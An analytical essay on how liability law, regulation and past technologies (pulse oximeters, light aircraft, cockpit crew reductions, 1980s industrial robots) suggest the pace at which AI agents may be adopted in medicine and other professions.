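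For software, strict liability and negligence are more alike than they sound. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter, explains that an influential 1998 guide for American judges recommended weighing the risks of a product's design against its usefulness, which is much like asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Strict liability still covers manufacturing faults, such as a cracked part in one aeroplane. But every copy of a program is the same, so a fault in an AI agent will nearly always be a design fault.

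### Why following custom is safe

Courts decide whether a doctor took reasonable care largely by looking at what other doctors do. The legal scholars Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argue in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that this reliance on common practice in effect taxes innovators and subsidises people who copy conventional technology.

Suppose the usual treatment injures two patients in 1,000, a new device injures only one, and each successful claim costs $1 million. A doctor who follows custom is hard to sue, so perhaps one injury in ten leads to a payment, and the expected cost is $200 per patient. A doctor who uses the device has to defend departing from custom, so perhaps four injuries in ten lead to a payment, and the expected cost is $400. The device halves the injuries but doubles the doctor's expected legal costs. The payment rates are invented, but the device would raise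 those costs whenever its injuries were more than twice as likely to lead to a payment.

Automation also moves risk from the operator to the maker. According to *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring*, American insurers paid about 1.5 claims for every 10,000 anaesthetics. At that rate, an anaesthesiologist with 1,000 patients a year would face a paid claim about once every seven years. A company whose machines treated a million patients a year equally safely would face about 150. It could insure against these claims and raise its price to cover the premium. But all its machines would run the same software, so one bad update could injure hundreds of patients at once, which is much harder to insure than the scattered mistakes of separate doctors.

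Some companies accept liability to win customers. The maker of the eye-disease software did, but few diabetic patients got the test, so doctors' fear of lawsuits can't have been the only obstacle.

### Pulse oximetry

A pulse oximeter is a small sensor, usually clipped to a finger, that measures how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Before anaesthesiologists had it, they judged oxygen levels partly by the patient's colour. John Eichhorn, an anaesthesiologist, writes in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020) that some looked up from their crosswords about every five minutes, and a few left the room.

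Anaesthesiologists were also expensive to insure. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals they made up 3% of the medical faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) reports that questions from Harvard's malpractice insurer prompted the department to act. In 1985 a committee that Eichhorn chaired wrote mandatory rules for monitoring patients, and in October 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar rules for the whole country.

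Both groups deliberately called their rules "standards of care" instead of guidelines. The standard of care is the level of care the law expects of a professional. Eichhorn explains that anyone who wilfully ignored the published standards and injured a patient would certainly lose the lawsuit. Custom, which had protected doctors who did without new monitors, now exposed them to liability. In the invented example, suppose nine in ten injuries now lead to a payment if the doctor did without the device, and one in ten if the doctor used it. The expected cost becomes $1,800 per patient without the device and $100 with it.

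The oximeter came into the rules gradually. A member of the Harvard committee recalls in PSQH's *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership* that the committee left it out because it expected influential older colleagues to resist, and that the decision almost caused a rift. The Harvard department reported in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) that it had expected resistance but met none, which is less impressive given this omission. The national rules of 1986 only "encouraged" oximetry, because the society didn't want to require a device that some hospitals couldn't yet get. The society made continuous oximetry compulsory in 1989.

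Insurers were already giving doctors discounts for using oximetry. *Anesthesiologists' Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990) describes a 1987 agreement in Massachusetts that gave anaesthesiologists 15% or 20% off, depending on the type of policy, if they followed the national standards and, where appropriate, used oximetry and capnography, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The insurer also moved them into lower risk classes. By July 1990, each doctor's annual premium had fallen from $24,268 to about $13,800. Louisiana's insurer required oximeters and gave a 20% discount. Insurers in Alabama, Indiana, Kansas, Texas and Wisconsin offered discounts of up to 20% or 25% for using the devices or following the standards.

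Patients probably became safer too, though the evidence is weaker than the falling premiums suggest. Eichhorn, who helped to write the standards, reports that catastrophic accidents at the Harvard hospitals fell more than fivefold after they came in, but this is a before-and-after comparison. None of the six claims made in Massachusetts in the second half of 1987 for injuries from lack of oxygen involved a doctor in the discount scheme, but the most careful doctors may have joined first. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a later US government review, included only two studies, Eichhorn's and a randomised trial. Doctors in the late 1980s never expected a trial of the standards as a whole, because accidents were so rare and it would be unethical to leave one group unmonitored. Liability can therefore spread a device before anyone has firmly established how much it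 helps.

The oximeter had advantages that an AI agent may lack. Eichhorn says that a majority of American anaesthesiologists already followed the 1986 rules in their own way, so the legal threat mainly pushed the reluctant ones to comply. Such a threat raises the final level of adoption and speeds up the second half of the curve, but does little to shorten the slow start.

The standards also required a qualified anaesthesia professional to stay in the room throughout every anaesthetic for surgery. They made it legally dangerous to work without a monitor, and equally dangerous to rely on the monitor alone. Liability was speeding the adoption of assistive technology and slowing that of autonomous technology, such as Sedasys, a sedation machine designed to make the specialist unnecessary.

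The society is unlikely to act so quickly again. Eichhorn thinks it will probably never write another detailed standard of care, partly because of the legal consequences. Its committees now search the literature at length and debate the evidence before they endorse a practice.

### Evidence from patents

Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, used patent records to study both effects. Many American states cap the damages that a court can award for pain and suffering. Galasso and Luo used inventors' addresses to match patents with states, and their summary for the Cato Institute reports that patenting in medical instruments was about 14% lower where a cap applied. If liability mainly scared doctors away from new devices, patenting should have been higher under a cap, because doctors would have had less to fear.

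They call their explanation defensive adoption. Doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make injuries less likely, so when the fear eases, demand falls and inventors have less reason to work on such devices. The effect was largest in the medical fields where malpractice claims are most likely, which fits this explanation. But a company can sell its devices in every state, so a cap in one state should affect that state's inventors only if they work mainly with local doctors. Patents also measure invention rather than adoption, and a hospital can adopt a device long after it is patented.

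The result was very different when the risk fell on a supplier. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants and whose exposure to lawsuits had suddenly increased. They compared the change in implant patents with the change in patents in fields that the new risk did not affect, a method called difference-in-differences. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the polymer companies' own field showed no significant change. A company that sells polymers to many industries may lose little by refusing to supply implant makers, but the implant makers may have no other supplier.

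Medical AI has a similar supply chain. A start-up that sells an agent to clinics will often build it on a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The model company may earn a few thousand dollars from that customer and face a claim for millions if a patient dies. It could forbid medical use in its terms, and the start-up would lose its product even if no one had sued.

### Light aircraft and the 1994 law

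The American light aircraft industry is a well-known example of liability damaging a market. Small aircraft can fly for decades, and until 1994 the victims of a crash could sue the manufacturer however old the aircraft was. Shipments fell from 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Cessna and Beech shut down most of their production of single-engine piston aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt. According to AIN (2024), an aviation news service, most people blamed product liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then barred lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft more than 18 years after its delivery. The manufacturers returned, and by 2000 shipments had tripled to 2,816.

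The recovery was real, but 2,816 aircraft is only 16% of the 1978 figure. The average new piston aircraft also cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation. The GAO's six experts rated the law as the most important cause of the recovery, but three of them were officials of aviation associations. The six also attributed the earlier slump to recessions, high running costs and changing hobbies, and part of the recovery to a strong economy and schemes that let companies share an aircraft.

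The slump also raised the liability cost per new aircraft. Claims and legal defence cost the industry $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. In 1987 the main manufacturers put the cost at $70,000 to $100,000 for every aircraft they built. Spread over the 18,000 aircraft shipped in 1978, $210 million would have been about $12,000 each. The claims came from aircraft already flying, so every fall in sales left fewer buyers to pay for them. AI developers can avoid some of this problem because they can switch off old versions of an agent, whereas manufacturers could not withdraw aircraft they had sold as far back as 1946.

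The law also changed how people used the aircraft. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) found that after an aircraft turned 18 and its owner could no longer sue the manufacturer, people flew it less, and less often at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The manufacturer's safety work was long finished by then, so any change had to come from owners and pilots. A later version of the paper, quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013), estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% and attributed most of the drop to changes in how much and when people flew.

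Protecting the manufacturers therefore encouraged them to build aircraft and encouraged owners of old aircraft to fly them less. A hospital that couldn't recover its losses from an agent's developer might likewise give the agent fewer cases and keep the hard ones for doctors. The number of hospitals with an agent could then rise while each hospital's use of it stayed low.

### The law on AI in December 2026

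The European Union is about to make developers more clearly responsible for defective products. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market after 8 December 2026. The directive's introductory text says that the law should treat AI developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*. A company is also a manufacturer if it sells somebody else's agent under its own name or develops a product for its own use, so a hospital that builds its own agent could be one.

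An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. But when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows they are likely. This should help patients, few of whom could show why a neural network chose a particular dose. The developer can rebut the presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Countries may remove that defence, and Finland will continue to do without it.

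A European developer can't use a contract to limit what it owes a victim, and a court won't reduce its liability because somebody else was also at fault. If an agent recommends a fatal dose and a doctor carelessly approves it, the patient's family can claim in full from the developer, which may then try to recover part of the money from others. Requiring a doctor's approval therefore protects the developer less than it might expect.

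The directive matters much less for agents that handle money, because it covers death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October that clients who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves.

National governments are also behind schedule. They have until 9 December to write the directive into their own law. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and twelve other countries had drafts (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, and members of the European Parliament split in October over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist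 allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026).

Insurers will decide how much of this risk companies can pass on. Reed Smith, a law firm, advises companies to check their existing policies, including any exclusions, against the directive. If an insurer excludes claims that involve AI, a large hospital group can set aside its own money to cover them, but a small clinic or start-up probably can't. Such an exclusion would have the opposite effect of the Massachusetts discounts.

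Members of the US Congress have proposed several ways to make AI developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Despite the word "products", that is essentially a negligence test. The CLAIM Act, a proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by third parties against companies that develop AI, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions. This would affect agents more than chatbots, because a system that takes many steps without approval has more chances to do something nobody asked for.

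### When liability would speed up AI agents

Liability is most likely to speed adoption of AI that works alongside a professional and prevents mistakes that already lead to lawsuits. Software that checks prescriptions for dangerous doses is a good candidate. Insurers could see its effect in their claims, and a doctor could use it without giving up any decisions. Once most doctors had such software, a doctor without it would find a fatal overdose very hard to defend, and the remaining hospitals would probably buy it quickly.

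For years, liability will probably slow the adoption of agents that replace professionals. Customary practice favours the human doctor, and the developer faces claims that used to be spread across thousands of doctors. Stricter liability rules for developers could still increase adoption slightly, since a hospital may be more willing to use an agent if someone else will pay for its errors. But they could also persuade developers and their suppliers to stay out of medicine, as the polymer case suggests. Which effect is larger may depend on whether developers can buy insurance.

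Legal pressure would favour autonomous agents only if working without one came to look careless. Courts are unlikely to take that view while few hospitals use agents, so some hospitals would have to adopt them without that pressure. Large hospital systems that insure themselves are the most likely to go first, as Harvard did in 1985, because they keep the savings from every injury they prevent. A malpractice discount for using an AI agent would be a good early sign that liability had started to push adoption forward. In Massachusetts, the discount for using an oximeter came two years before the national requirement.

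## Aircraft automation and the size of the cockpit crew

The oximeter spread through American operating theatres without removing the anaesthetist, and airline cockpits have a similar history. Aircraft now do much of the flying themselves, but regulators require at least two pilots on a jet airliner, as they did in the mid-1960s. Aviation therefore has two adoption curves that are easy to confuse, one for the functions that aircraft perform automatically and one for the removal of people from the cockpit. The first is a guide to how quickly professionals might get new AI tools, but the second is a better guide to when AI agents might replace them.

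### How automated functions spread

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts jet airliners into four generations by their cockpit technology. The table below combines its dates with dates from Flight International, a trade magazine. The last row comes from a European report on single-pilot flight.

| Function | In service from | How it spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
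| Early automatic flight systems | 1952, on the first jet airliners | In new aircraft |
| More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1964 | In new aircraft |
| Terrain warning | The generation that began in 1980 | In new aircraft, and by mandate in older ones |
| Flight management computer, which navigates along a stored route | 1982 | In new aircraft, as manufacturers competed |
| Digital fly-by-wire | 1988 | In new aircraft only |
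| Emergency automatic landing | In some small aircraft by 2025 | In aircraft that one pilot can fly |

Fly-by-wire shows how slowly a feature can spread when manufacturers have to build it into the aircraft. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the rudder and other surfaces and block commands that would put the aircraft in danger. The Airbus A320 introduced the digital version in 1988. Thirty-seven years later, in 2025, fly-by-wire jets made 59% of jet airline flights. On Epoch AI's trend lines, a household technology launched in 2022 would reach 70% adoption in about 13 years.

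The share of flights on fly-by-wire jets has also barely changed lately. Airbus' *Generations of Jet* gives about 19 million of 32 million flights for 2023, which is also about 59%. One reason may be that an airline could still replace its whole fleet with new jets that lack fly-by-wire, since Airbus places Boeing's 737 MAX in the previous generation.

The safety benefit of fly-by-wire hasn't made airlines adopt it much faster. Over the past ten years, fly-by-wire jets had 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus sells fly-by-wire jets and has an interest in crediting the technology, and the older jets may fly for airlines with less money for training. Even if fly-by-wire explains the whole gap, the difference is about 1.4 fatal accidents a year across the 14 million flights that older jets made in 2025. An airline has little reason to scrap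 a working aircraft early to avoid a risk that small.

Warning systems can spread much faster than fly-by-wire. Mechanics can install a terrain or collision warning in an old cockpit, so regulators can order every airline to have one by a fixed date, and have done so. The deadline replaces thousands of separate purchasing decisions. Regulators couldn't do the same for fly-by-wire without making airlines rebuild or scrap their aircraft, and safety features built into new cars are similarly hard to add to old ones. An AI agent that runs on existing computers is more like a warning system, because it can be added without replacing the equipment.

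Competition also affects how soon a function appears in new aircraft. According to Flight International, Airbus was a newcomer in the late 1970s and innovated because it needed a visible advantage over Boeing. Electronic displays first appeared in airline cockpits in 1982, but Boeing put them into the 737 only in 1986, when Australian airlines demanded them.

None of these functions removed a pilot from the cockpit. Airliners have been able to land themselves at suitably equipped airports for decades, but two pilots still sit at the controls during these landings.

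### How the flight engineer left

Many early jets carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems. The DC-9-10 and the BAC-111, which needed only two pilots, entered American service in the mid-1960s, and the Boeing 737 followed a few years later. Flight management computers didn't arrive until 1982, so they don't explain why airlines began flying jets without engineers.

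*Analysis of Aircraft Fleets of U.S. Major Airlines Since Deregulation* (Ferrer, 1992) found that airlines responded very favourably to any change that could lower operating costs, including two-person cockpits. By 1980, about fifteen years after the first jets with two-person cockpits, such aircraft made up about 24% of the American scheduled fleet and 42% of its passenger departures.

Pilots' unions resisted smaller cockpit crews. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines received its first 737 in February 1968 but had to fly the type with a crew of three until 1981. Eastern Air Lines, the first customer for the Boeing 757, agreed under union pressure to keep the third seat.

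The dispute peaked over the DC-9-80, a larger DC-9 that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association objected. In March 1981, after an agreement with the union averted a walkout, President Reagan appointed a three-person task force to review the decision, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

In its 120 days, the task force borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings, observed dozens of flights and tried a Boeing 767 simulator. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) sets out both cases in detail.

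Supporters of a third crew member argued that:

- two pilots could become overloaded in situations that were unpredictable but common;
- automated systems were less reliable than manufacturers said, and often added work;
- a third pair of eyes would help to avoid collisions in crowded skies;
- one of the pilots might fall ill.

Supporters of two-person crews replied that jets flown by two people had a safety record at least as good as jets flown by three. They thought a third person with little to do would get bored and distract the others. If calls from the airline or trouble in the cabin were interrupting the pilots, they argued, the solution was to keep those interruptions out of the cockpit.

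The task force found unanimously that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member "would not be justified in the interest of safety". It reached the same conclusion about the 757, the 767 and the Airbus A310, which were still in development.

McLucas and colleagues cited the 1980 accident record, which was weaker evidence for the safety of two-person jets than it looked. American airlines had no fatal accidents in more than four million scheduled passenger flights that year, but two-person jets made only about 1.7 million of those flights. If their true rate had been one fatal accident per million flights, they would have had about an 18% chance of getting through the year without one. Their fifteen years of ordinary airline service were much better evidence, and McLucas and colleagues were careful not to claim that smaller crews had caused the fall in accidents.

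They also noticed that pilots who flew in crews of three tended to doubt that two-person crews were as safe, while those who flew in pairs tended to think they were. Professionals may therefore become less opposed to a new arrangement after working with it, but this does little to get the first ones to try it.

Boeing delivered both the 757 and the 767 in 1982 with two-person cockpits, but Australian Aviation's *Two Versus Three* reported that Ansett had ordered its 767s with three cockpit seats. Flight engineers on older jets generally kept their jobs until airlines retired the aircraft, so fleet turnover slowed the removal of engineers as well as the spread of automated functions.

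### One pilot in the cruise

Long flights carry three or four pilots so they can take turns resting. Manufacturers have proposed sending only two, who would take turns flying alone during the cruise while the other slept. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* reported that Airbus and Dassault were pushing for the change and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) might allow a limited form of it as early as 2027.

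EASA opened a formal rulemaking task in December 2023 (*Terms of Reference*). It also commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, of whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) went through each possible event of a flight, from a routine radio call to a fire or a hijacking, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments, one on sleep, fatigue and boredom in an Airbus A320 simulator and one on equipment failures and emergencies in an A350 simulator. Each solo period was planned to last 150 minutes, including the time the sleeping pilot needed to wake up and hear a briefing.

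The most serious hazard is a pilot who collapses, or slowly stops functioning, with nobody there to see it. In an older experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds, and sometimes four minutes, to notice that something was wrong with a colleague. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could detect all kinds of incapacitation as well as a second pilot. Eye trackers may work poorly with sunglasses or in poor light, and the researchers expected pilots to reject sensors attached to the body. A member of the cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that would be too slow in some cases, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

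Fatigue makes the problem worse. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The resting pilot can't take over immediately, because people can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 35,000 feet, that pilot would have 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

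A lone pilot also has nobody to catch mistakes. In the A350 experiment, a pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the mistake went uncorrected until the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between visits on average, which is shorter than the solo period.

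Some results supported the proposal. Pilots flying alone rated their workload as comfortable in normal conditions. Crews handled an engine fire just as well after an interrupted solo period as without one, but in that test the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. The experiment also had few participants.

Rutten and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted the finding and added that it applied to current cockpits. The finding reflects missing evidence, because the researchers couldn't test the systems meant to replace the second pilot. The manufacturers designing those systems hadn't given them the details.

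The savings are uncertain too. The study expected no economic benefit, assuming Europe would keep its current limits on pilots' working hours. Manufacturers presumably expect regulators to relax the limits, since an airline that sends two pilots instead of four would save a lot of money.

Flying with one pilot from take-off to landing would be much harder to achieve than removing the flight engineer, which still left two people who could fly the aircraft. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, point out that if the only pilot collapses near the ground, the aircraft has to take over almost instantly. It would need to complete or abandon the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. An aircraft that can do all this can fly without a pilot, so flying with one pilot takes nearly the same automation as flying with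 none.

The same difficulty could arise in a hospital where one doctor on duty supervised many agents. If the agents had to work safely whenever that doctor was busy or unwell, they would need to be nearly good enough to work without a doctor.

EASA plans to develop a "smart cockpit" that would monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload, and to use the technology first with two pilots aboard. It would consider smaller crews only after the technology had proved its benefit in normal service. This resembles running an AI agent alongside doctors before letting it treat anyone alone. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 EASA was also moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation.

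### Aircraft that one pilot already flies

Many smaller aircraft already fly with one pilot. According to EASA, European commercial flights can operate with a single pilot at night or on instruments only in turboprops with nine or fewer passenger seats. For instrument flights, the aircraft must also have an autopilot that can at least hold its height and heading, so the rule allows one fewer pilot on condition that a machine does part of the work. In the companion report, Rutten and colleagues explain that large aircraft are treated differently because a crash would kill many more people.

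American accident records from the 1980s show how much a second pilot matters when the other is incapacitated. In 32 cases a pilot became incapacitated on a charter flight, and 32 people died, all on flights with a single pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 such cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Charter aircraft differ from airliners in other ways, and accident files may omit single-pilot flights that ended well, but the difference in deaths is too large for these factors to explain fully.

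In some small aircraft, an emergency landing system takes over when it detects that the pilot can no longer fly, or when a passenger presses a button, and lands the aircraft without help. Similar systems can start a descent automatically if the cabin loses pressure, or guide a pilot whose only engine has failed towards an airport within reach.

Automatic landing of this kind is autonomous use in a high-stakes role, and regulators allowed it while refusing to let airliners fly with one pilot. The likely reason is that if the only pilot is unconscious, the plane will probably crash without it, so a system that lands safely nine times in ten would save many lives. Using the same system to replace a healthy second pilot would be a disaster. AI agents may likewise gain their first autonomous roles where no professional is available, and success there would be weak evidence of when agents will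 replace professionals who are available.

Regulators can also take permission away. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let trained pilots fly alone in certain Cessna Citation jets certified for two-pilot crews. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reported that the arrangement was 40 years old and that the decision affected roughly 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that flights with one pilot had twice the accident rate of flights with two. The FAA also found incomplete and falsified training records, and it denied or rescinded the exemptions of 13 of the 14 training providers.

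Bad training could therefore explain some of the accidents. Business Jet Traveler's *Are Two Pilots Safer Than One?* (2026) found that two pilots were usually safer in business jets, but that for a few models the second pilot made no difference to the accident rate. Daleo (2026) reports in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations* that by October the FAA's administrator was open to restoring single-pilot flying by another means.

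Adoption curves rarely allow for this kind of reversal. Hall observed that people seldom abandon a technology once they have adopted it, but that assumes the choice is theirs. A hospital could be satisfied with an AI agent and still have to stop using it because other hospitals had used it carelessly.

### Do unions keep the second pilot aboard?

Supporters of smaller crews can argue that unions and nervous passengers, rather than safety evidence, keep two pilots in the cockpit. History partly supports them. United flew the 737 with an unnecessary third person for 13 years, and a threatened walkout preceded the 1981 task force. Today's campaign for two-pilot crews is openly about jobs as well as safety. *Safety Starts With 2*, a campaign page of the International Transport Workers' Federation, warns of "automation-driven de-staffing" that would spread from the cockpit to the cabin and the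 control tower.

The unions have a reasonable answer. In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization's 2025 assembly, the federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) argue that the proposal solves no safety problem and exists to cut labour costs. Airlines and manufacturers stand to gain from smaller crews just as pilots stand to lose, so motives don't settle the question. McLucas's task force made the same point in 1981, when it refused to attribute either side's position to money alone.

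Later events also fit the union explanation poorly. The pilots' association lost in 1981, when two-person jets had been in service for fifteen years. By then all but two of the airlines flying the 737 used two pilots. Union pressure delayed the change at particular airlines but didn't stop it across the industry.

European rules require two pilots on every commercial jet flight, including those that carry only freight. Passengers' fears can't explain why cargo jets have two pilots, but they might matter on passenger flights even if unions didn't, since no airline would want to be the first to advertise a single pilot.

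The hazards in the European study are also specific enough to test, and the results don't depend on union opinion. For example, a test can show whether a machine notices a collapsed pilot within about 90 seconds. So safety evidence probably explains most of why the crew hasn't shrunk below two, while unions explain part of the timing.

The question regulators choose also matters. The 1981 task force asked whether two pilots were safe and whether adding a third would make flying safer, so doubt about the evidence favoured the smaller crew. The 2025 study examined whether one pilot could match two, so doubt favoured the larger crew. A health regulator could similarly ask whether a doctor's check makes an accurate agent any safer, or whether the agent alone is as safe as the agent and the doctor together. It could reach opposite decisions from the same data depending on which question it chose.

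Cargo flights could eventually show how strong the union objection is. If new systems in two-pilot cockpits can detect incapacitation as quickly as a colleague, and regulators still refuse to let freight aircraft cruise with one pilot, opposition to job losses will look like a much better explanation for the refusal. That test is some way off. Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had postponed its decision by three years, to about 65 years after the first two-pilot jets entered American service.

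## Industrial robots and the forecasts made for them in the 1980s

A factory owner could replace a welder with a robot without the kind of regulatory approval an airline needs to fly with fewer pilots. Industrial robots therefore give some idea of how fast automation spreads when it requires few approvals. Forecasters also made precise predictions about robots in the early 1980s, and enough time has passed to check them.

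Unimation, the first company to make industrial robots, began selling them in 1961 and made no profit until 1975, according to the New York Review of Books. Twenty years after the first sales, American factories had only about 4,700 robots, yet magazines were running cover stories about a robot revolution. Participants in a US congressional hearing in 1983 said about 5,000 robots were in use and 100,000 to 150,000 were possible by 1990.

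### The forecasts and their score

Hunt and Hunt's *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983) criticised exaggerated forecasts, including one that 1.5 million technicians would maintain American robots by 1990. Even on the robot industry's most optimistic forecast, that would have been ten technicians per robot. Hunt and Hunt expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990, up from about 7,000 at the end of 1982, which meant growth of 30% to 40% a year.

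They based their range on estimates of how many robots carmakers and other manufacturers would use for each of five kinds of work (welding, assembly, painting, loading machines, and everything else), rather than on extending a growth curve. They interviewed robot makers and users, compared other forecasts, and took account of the carmakers' announced plans, which came to nearly 20,000 robots by 1990. They assumed slow economic growth for the low estimate and a return to the post-war average for the high one. They did not assume a particular technical breakthrough for either.

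The United States had 37,000 robots in September 1991, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991), so it probably had slightly fewer at the end of 1990. The table compares that count with the forecasts Hunt and Hunt collected and their own.

| Forecaster | US robots in 1990 | Multiple of 37,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunt and Hunt, low | 50,000 | 1.4 |
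| Hunt and Hunt, high | 100,000 | 2.7 |
| Robot Institute of America, the trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Paul Aron, Daiwa Securities | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Laura Conigliaro, investment analyst | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan survey of experts | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Joseph Engelberger, head of Unimation | 150,000 | 4.1 |

Every forecast was too high, even the most cautious figure in the table, which was off by about a third. The country passed 50,000 robots about four years late, based on the 53,000 that WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) reports for the start of 1995. It passed 150,000 about 15 years late, based on the 158,000 reported in Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*.

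Hunt and Hunt's own book contained the data for a better forecast. It covered two earlier technologies, digital computers and numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal according to programmed instructions. The country had 7,600 computers in 1961, about as many as it had robots in 1982, and 56,800 eight years later. It had 8,100 of the machine tools in 1965 and 26,700 eight years later. If robots had multiplied as fast as computers, there would have been about 52,000 in 1990, and if they had multiplied as fast as the machine tools, about 23,000. The actual number fell between the two. These precedents gave a better forecast than the plans announced by the companies that were going to buy the robots, though with only two precedents the forecast could easily have missed.

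### A boom that fitted the forecasts

For three years the forecasts looked right or, if anything, too cautious. *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (Tani, 1987) gives 20,000 American robots for 1985, slightly more than Hunt and Hunt's high estimate required by then.

Robot sales then fell from 6,748 in 1985 to 5,713 in 1986, according to Tech Monitor, which put General Motors at 40% of the market. In IndustryWeek's *That Was Then*, the head of the trade association recalls that General Motors had cancelled several large orders and that IBM, General Electric and Westinghouse left the business. The number of robots grew by about 11% a year from 1985 to 1991, down from about 42% a year over the previous three years, and then by 10% or 11% a year until 2005. A logistic curve fitted in 1985 could not have predicted this sudden drop followed by two decades of growth at a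 steady rate, because growth on such a curve slows as adoption nears the ceiling.

The carmakers blamed slow sales and a shortage of cash, which were probably part of the reason, but their plans also depended on robots that did not yet work. General Motors had 17 assembly robots in 1980 and planned to have 5,000 by 1990, more than a third of its planned robot total. Most were due after 1985. Hunt and Hunt had noticed this and warned that assembly needed better technology, a reorganised factory floor, or both. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* adds that early American robots were often too complicated and that buyers expected unrealistic productivity gains.

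According to the Chicago Fed, American manufacturers bought robots in the late 1970s and early 1980s partly because analysts foresaw large productivity gains. If so, the fast growth up to 1985 was weak evidence that the analysts were right.

### The cost of fitting a robot into a factory

A robot of the early 1980s usually could not see or feel. It repeated a programmed movement and failed if a part was out of position or the wrong size. Factories therefore had to position every part exactly, and the equipment and engineering around a robot together usually cost more than the robot. Hunt and Hunt reproduce estimates by William Tanner and William Adolfson for two typical installations in the car industry, grouped here into four kinds of cost.

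| Cost | One robot loading a machine | Twelve robots welding car bodies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots | $55,000 (44%) | $850,000 (34%) |
| Tools, conveyors, fixtures, site work and moving equipment | $30,000 (24%) | $950,000 (38%) |
| Design, controls, programming, training and output lost during start-up | $35,000 (28%) | $650,000 (26%) |
| Guard rails and other safety devices | $5,000 (4%) | $50,000 (2%) |
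| Total | $125,000 | $2.5 million |

Even if the robot had been free, the single-robot installation would have cost $70,000, so falling robot prices could not help much. Safety equipment was a small part of the bill, so its cost can't explain why factories bought so few robots.

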